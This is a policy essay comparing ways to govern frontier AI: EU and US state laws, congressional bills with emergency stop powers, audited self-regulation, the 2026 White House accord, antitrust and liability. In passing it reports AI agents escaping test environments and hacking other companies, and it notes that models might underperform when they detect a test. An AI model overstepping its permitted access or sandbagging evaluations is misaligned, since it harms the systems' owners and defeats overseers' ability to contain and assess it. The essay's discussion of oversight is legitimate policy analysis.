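The EU's AI Act comes closest to what supporters of binding law want. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider has to test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary by examining the source code. If it finds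 a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the order would apply only to the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from customers in Paris and keep using it in its own laboratory in San Francisco.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. But the Act also requires providers of the riskiest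 models to reduce risks that stem from development, as well as from sale or use. If the exemption applies, Europe's strongest safety law would not cover the stage at which these incidents happened.

The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act deal with the owner's power over information platforms. X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search must follow the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, which require them to assess each year whether their services harm elections or public debate. If an owner tilted the feed towards a candidate, the company would have to assess and reduce the risk this created, and approved researchers could request data to check for this. The Online Safety Act concentrates on illegal content and on protecting children. The version Parliament passed in 2023 covered a chatbot only if it searched the web or let users share content with one another.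 Under the Act, Ofcom can prosecute senior managers when their company ignores the regulator's demands for information. Regulators have used both laws in response to Grok's sexualised images.

### Companies that write their own rules

The American state laws are mainly about disclosure. California's and New York's legislatures wrote, in nearly identical words, that they wanted more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care (for New York's version, see the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A large developer must publish and follow a "framework" that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks.

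The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, leaves much to the developer, which chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. The developer can weaken them later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The Act's yearly outside audit is new in American law, but as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, auditors check whether companies meet their own standards, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

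The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In Illinois, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In September, the sponsors of the three state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Yet under the Illinois law, a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into a company without injuring anyone, unless the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

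Illinois also requires these developers to disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone who holds an interest of 5% or more, but a listed company only has to name those who hold at least 50%. If "interest" means shares and not votes, a listed company could leave out a founder who owns less than half of its shares but controls it because those shares carry ten votes each.

The fines are small. An analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

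In the earlier example, skipping the precaution left the company $100 million better off. A fine changes that decision only if

chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > $100 million

A $1 million fine is too small to make a company take a precaution costing about $100 million, even if the company is certain to pay the fine. A court would have to find about a hundred separate violations for the fines to match that cost. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million, so it would take the precaution if it saw more than a one in six chance of paying the maximum.

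The state laws could still influence a company in other ways. They protect employees who report dangers, investors read the frameworks, and a broken promise can become evidence in a lawsuit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks, which disclosure laws help to do. But none of the three laws expressly empowers a state official to halt a dangerous model, so the case for binding safety law in the United States rests largely on bills that Congress has not passed.

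### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of these is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on July 23. It has three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it.
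- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports to the government at least every six months.

This is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since spending largely determines the tier. The bill also removes the requirement that someone be hurt before a stolen or uncontrolled model counts as an incident.

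The licensed verifier goes further than an Illinois auditor, because it judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and not just whether the developer follows them. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can meet this standard without taking every precaution that is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, an expected loss of $2 billion. The model would meet the standard without the $200 million precaution, even though that precaution would cut the expected loss by $1 billion, five times its cost.

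An unfavorable assessment also has limited consequences. The developer must describe within 14 days what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations. The bill lists fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to it, but none for having inadequate safeguards. Regulations might close that gap. If they don't, a developer that disagrees with its verifier could say so by the deadline and continue as before, unless the danger was imminent.

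For imminent danger, the bill creates a power to stop that works in steps:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts a model's development, release or use inside the company. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
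3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order before then.

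Unlike the European power, this one covers training and internal use. A company that disobeys an order could be fined $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year, and anyone who wilfully directs a violation, including a controlling owner, could go to prison for up to ten years. Personal liability matters because a controlling owner can treat a corporate fine as a business expense shared with other shareholders, but would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

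The bill would give this power to one political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security official but can overrule them. To limit improvisation, the bill makes the procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export controls for this purpose, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. But an administration could still restrict a model by giving a different reason. Because a model's lead over its competitors can last only weeks, a wrong provisional order could do lasting commercial damage before any judge considered whether it was justified.

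### A duty of care, and a ban

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a more general bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about it in September, before any text was public. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not settled how strong the blocking power should be or who would run the safety tests.

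A duty of care could require more of developers than the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. Courts that apply the usual negligence test ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under that test, a developer would have to spend $200 million to prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, however useful the model was. The drawback is that a developer may not learn what reasonable care required until a court rules on it.

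Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

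Some of the bill's criteria already describe existing systems. Frontier models write their developers' code, and AI agents have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion or only one. If one is enough, the ban would apply to models that companies already sell. Supporters may want that, but it differs from banning only hypothetical future systems.

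A more modest bill from Representative Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the day it was introduced and referred to committee. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

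Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They can control the agenda but can't legislate alone, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has preferred voluntary measures, such as the accord that leading technology executives signed with him in September.

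AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 4, 2026) found no clear consensus on the main ideas for a final law. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

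### Can regulators keep up?

Opponents of binding law doubt that officials know enough to judge frontier models or can act before their rules are out of date. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the Illinois debate that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports.

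This objection has some merit, since a verifier weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would have to quantify both. But the developer has the same problem, and can't call a model safe on evidence too weak for an outsider to call it dangerous. The law can at least require the developer to explain its reasoning to someone whose income does not depend on the release.

Government can also bring in expertise it lacks. The European Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed verifiers, who must have no industry ties that compromise their independence. They would lose their licences if advances in technology made their methods obsolete. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless, so the threat of losing a licence has to be their main reason to be careful.

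The complaint that legislation is too slow is harder to answer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. The sponsors of the three state laws concede that AI will probably advance faster than government can act, so they called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. They insisted that this should not replace legislation.

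Supporters reply that rules are slow to write but can be quick to use. Once Congress has created an emergency power, an official can use it the same day. That is a good argument for passing a general law early and leaving the details to an agency. This approach would also suit Ball and Ramakrishnan, since a list of large companies goes out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous capabilities.

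The FRONTIER Act follows this advice only in part, because it lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the emergency power would not cover a developer that had never trained anything larger unless Congress amended the law.

### One rulebook or fifty

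The industry's other main objection is that a company selling the same model in every state should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. It would prefer that federal law override US state law, which is called preemption. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but this one directed federal agencies to challenge them. The Senate had already rejected a ten-year suspension of such laws by 99 votes to 1.

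The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those counts cover state AI legislation generally, so they provide little information about laws on catastrophic risk, of which Illinois's was only the third.

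The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are much alike. All use the same thresholds, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that together they have effectively created a national standard. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest version everywhere. For example, California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies all three. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law if one is passed. The objection to differing state laws has more force for the many other state AI laws, which vary much more and affect far more businesses than the handful of very large companies covered by the frontier safety laws.

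The main dispute is over what a federal law should do to stronger state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. The version they introduced in July was narrower but permanent. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws that do not single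 out developers.

The bill could also free developers from state duties before the federal ones begin. It does not delay preemption, but gives large developers at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and longer to hire verifiers. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

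On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. That answers Carson's criticism, and it would let states act when Congress is slow. It also gives the industry much less in return for accepting an emergency power over its models. If a bill needs Republican votes to override a veto, its sponsors may have to choose between a federal power to stop a dangerous model and the freedom of states to go further on everything else.

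## The case for company self-regulation under independent audit

Congress has passed none of those bills, but companies can regulate themselves without waiting for it. Under audited self-regulation, a developer writes its own safety rules and independent outsiders check whether it follows them. The first argument for this approach is that a developer's staff watch a model as it trains and can spot a fault months before any customer or inspector sees the finished product. The developer can also change a rule the same day, without the years of delay that the EU's AI Act faced.

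A company reporting on itself can leave things out. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet Dario Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted by the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. As a remedy, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) commits Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. These embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps its promises.

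Embedded evaluators could also reassure competitors that a company is keeping a promise to slow down, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying such promises. A company can bring them in faster than a legislature usually acts. Amodei published the essay in September, and evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about customers. A hospital or bank can use AI only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions, so it should prefer a developer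 that can show who checked the model.

In the earlier example, the $200 million precaution left the company $100 million worse off. It would pay for itself without any law if it attracted staff and customers worth more than $100 million to the company. But the evidence about recruits is Amodei's own account, and he acknowledges that this pull is strongest when a company leads the field, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that customers have to ask the questions and act on the answers. Otherwise, the first company to invest in oversight gets no return.

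### A brokers' regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. FINRA is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency.

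FINRA gets its authority from Congress. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let industries write their own binding codes, ruling that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to legislate. According to a Mercatus Center paper, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, then worked with the securities industry on a replacement, and Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938. Under the U.S. Code, an association of brokers must apply to the SEC for registration and submit its rules. The SEC also reviews later rule changes and hears appeals against penalties. Most firms that trade securities with the American public have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

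Hassabis's body would begin with none of this legal authority. Developers would voluntarily share models with it for up to 30 days before release, and industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use regularly updated tests to decide which models count as frontier models. These tests should age better than a fixed threshold for computing power, although a model that detects a test could score below its true ability. Once the reviews had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

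OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) likewise combines outside checks with company control. It proposes requiring a yearly independent audit and, eventually, a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the models and could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

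This spares developers delays by an understaffed agency, but it also weakens the check whenever CAISI falls behind. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint, adds that there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control and no pool of certified assessors. The institute suggests that government might do better to assess models itself, since only about five laboratories are at the frontier. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state frontier safety laws. If Congress did that first, it could leave the same gap as the FRONTIER Act.

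No chief executive of a leading developer proposes to rely on voluntary promises permanently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release from the start. Sam Altman favours an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. OpenAI's blueprint says that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. These executives treat self-regulation mostly as a stopgap while government builds an institution, and it is fair to judge it as one.

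### The accord of September 2026

President Trump prefers to leave the job with the companies. On September 29, 2026, he and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk signed, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump described it as morally binding. It has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

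1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It looks especially at cyberattacks and at biological and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
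4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and the accord states that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as already a success.

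The layers do add something, because Musk and Zuckerberg had not promised an outside audit of their frontier models' safety controls before the accord. But each company chooses its own auditor, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method. The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so, as in Illinois, a company can pass with controls that are meant to do little. The reports go to the board committee and not to the public.

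The fourth layer is weakest where one person controls the company. At SpaceX, members of an "independent" committee could owe their seats to Musk, whose decisions they would review. A committee at Meta would face the same problem with Zuckerberg. The accord does not protect either committee from being replaced if the owner objects.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility and the fact that auditors do not need a government licence. But it finds large gaps, because the accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution, or what happens to a new developer that never signed. Some established companies did not sign either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting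 but did not sign.

### Enforcing a public promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can act against companies that deceive customers. Cato notes that the FTC could bring such a case against a laboratory that publicly promises an independent audit and then skips it. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers and that it mattered to their choices.

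It should be easy to prove that a company never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that its controls were not robust, because the accord doesn't define "robust". The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, then can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That is enough money to change a company's decisions, but the penalty came seven years after the order, and frontier AI may cause harm much sooner than that.

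Cato also raises the opposite worry, that because the accord sets no limits on the government's response, an administration could punish a company it dislikes for breaking a vague promise, or use export controls instead of going to court.

### What happened to the promises of 2023

The accord has a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The companies promised, for example, to let outsiders search their models for dangerous flaws, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

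Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not disclose, so the scores measure openness better than safety. But a promise gives outsiders little reassurance if they cannot check it, and the 2023 commitments did not require a yearly audit.

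The accord improves on this by adding auditors and board committees, though it drops the promise of public reports on each model's capabilities. The earlier commitments also illustrate Cato's point about newcomers. Musk announced xAI in the same month that the first seven companies signed, and it became a frontier developer even though it was not among the 16 signatories.

### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a better test of self-regulation than counting promises. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

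- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose this interest in the idea.

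OpenAI can partly answer the first question by pointing to its Foundation's safety committee. To meet the test, it would also have to publish how often the committee has halted a release, even if the answer is never. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear whether management must comply if the board says no. At SpaceX, it is easy to name the person accountable for an approval, but nobody can overrule Musk.

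Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a written record before each important decision, stating who made it, who challenged it and how the decision-maker responded. The public would see a summary. The most informative number would be how many decisions changed after a challenge, because frequent stops alone could mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that the laboratory is careless.

Embedded evaluators only partly answer the second question. They can see a great deal but cannot stop a release. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has three advantages that Amodei's plan leaves out. The bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product.

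Supporters of self-regulation propose a remedy that would not need a law at first. Laboratories would pay evaluators through a common fund run by an independent body. They would also sign contracts that let a supervisor halt training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and agents working outside a closed test environment. Other industries have regulated themselves in similar ways. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread, and could suspend or expel any that failed the examination. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants through a common body since 1979.

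But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a laboratory facing the loss of years of work could withdraw or move the project to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore see the contract as a way to gain experience while legislators write a law. Even legal powers can go unused. Switzerland's bank regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

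On the third question, they would have each company publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to review it. Suppose a company builds a new generation every three months and one team takes five months to review each. After 18 months, the company has built six generations and the team has reviewed three. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still finish two months after the next generation was ready.

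Whether a company carries unresolved problems from one generation of models into the next matters more than how long its reviews take. A review's length does not prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies declare in advance which checks they must complete before going on, and publish any exceptions. OpenAI's experience shows why timing matters. In May, its engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from agents that had escaped their test environment, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

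### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, is wary of letting large technology companies set their own terms. In a 2023 New York Times essay, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, she warned that AI could entrench the few companies that control computing power and data, as earlier policy choices had let a few platforms entrench themselves. She insisted that existing competition and consumer laws apply fully to AI. Her warning is a serious objection to self-regulation, because companies that write safety standards together could favor themselves and burden their challengers.

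In response, Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers a voice on the board. The exemption protects small companies only until they can compete with the leaders, when the leaders have most reason to want them held back. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that smaller developers share supervisors to reduce costs, and insist that the companies under review not write the rules. Supporters of a slowdown can also answer that competition is part of the danger in this industry.

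American antitrust law complicates that answer. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work. Cooperation in the name of the public interest also does not always serve it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

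Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and public statements by several executives that AI is moving too fast do not necessarily amount to one.

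Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for sharing incident reports or test methods, which OpenAI's blueprint also proposes to protect by law. It would be less reassuring to companies that agreed on a maximum pace of development.

If Congress created a body like FINRA for AI, laboratories might lawfully slow down together under a public agency's supervision. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange were immune from antitrust suits because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them, and the same reasoning might apply to laboratories. But that immunity protected fixed prices that customers had paid for generations, and Khan is concerned that something similar could happen in AI. By November Amodei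 was asking for legislation that included speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. If a law set those limits, the companies would not need to agree on them, but they would no longer be regulating themselves.

### Who chooses the principles?

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that a company's principles for its AI would lack democratic authority even if they were excellent and auditors confirmed that the company followed them. The argument covers documents such as the constitution Anthropic publishes to describe the values and conduct it wants to train into its model Claude. Those choices affect what the model tells people about contested subjects, but the people affected did not choose the document's writers and cannot vote them out.

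Companies have experimented with asking the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's across nine social categories, such as age and religion, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution. In September 2026 Microsoft invited six weeks of public comments on a draft code of conduct for its models.

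These experiments suggest that public input can change the rules without making the model worse. But the company decides whom to ask and what to adopt, so the public has no power over the result. Microsoft can disregard every comment it receives, whereas a federal agency that invites comments on a proposed rule has to respond to the significant ones, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores them.

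Defenders of company principles can reply that a publisher does not need a vote to choose its editorial line, and that a government that wrote a chatbot's values would have a dangerous influence over public opinion. This is a strong argument for letting developers decide a model's tone and views. It is a much weaker argument for letting them decide whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the people at risk include many who never chose to use it. OpenAI's blueprint partly accepts this distinction. It says that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI development, but it leaves each decision to release a model with the developer.

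## The case for competition, liability and free speech

Two weeks before Jensen Huang signed the White House accord for Nvidia, he told a conference in San Francisco, "We don't need any new laws." People who share his view expect customers, competitors and courts to discipline owners better than a special regulator would, because customers can leave, competitors can enter the market and courts can award damages. Many of them add that the Constitution bars government from deciding what platforms show. Their argument doesn't require trusting the owners, because even a selfish owner wants to avoid mistakes that cost him money.

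### What Huang and Zuckerberg argued

Huang spoke on September 15, 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei argued on the same stage for slowing down (Stanciuc, 2026, *We don’t need any new laws*). Huang said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Two days later, at King Charles's meeting on AI, he urged lawmakers to regulate products instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

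In an interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he would accept more rules for self-driving cars if the existing ones have gaps. But he thinks AI companies that ask for regulation should get no relief from antitrust or product liability law, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. If laboratories truly cannot contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. No American official has clear legal power to shut them down, so doing it would take a court order or a new law.

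Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case on X on September 15, writing that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and that laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm" (Zuckerberg, 2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety without first asking its competitors to do the same. His August piece, *The Future is for Everyone*, called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warned against restricting advanced AI to a few institutions. He meant a balance among companies and users, since he holds a majority of the votes within Meta.

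Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories, so a slowdown could reduce its orders. Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Meta's August settlement of up to $18 billion, in which it admitted no wrongdoing, resolved state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The settlement supports Zuckerberg's point that liability can cost a company a great deal even when no shareholder can overrule its owner. But the maximum is only about a tenth of Meta's yearly revenue, and the settlement came years after dozens of states sued in 2023.

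The argument about customers works only for harm to customers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network would be satisfied with an agent that does what he asks. Similarly, people who leave X still live under the government that its remaining users help to elect.

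Competition gives customers alternatives. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports Huang's claim that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, grew from about 30% of adoption at the start of 2025 to about 70%. If he is right, a newcomer can build a business without training a model from scratch. That weakens any one owner's hold on the market, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

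### Why companies might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave this camp its best-known reason to distrust regulators. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. The industry may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or help in fixing prices. He pointed out that the US airline regulator had not let any new company into the main long-distance market since 1938.

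The theory assumes that people and companies get involved in lawmaking when they have enough at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $20 a year each, and the $2 billion is split equally among five companies. Each company gains $400 million a year and can hire many lobbyists, while few customers would spend a weekend reading a bill to save $20. Legislators therefore hear mainly from the companies.

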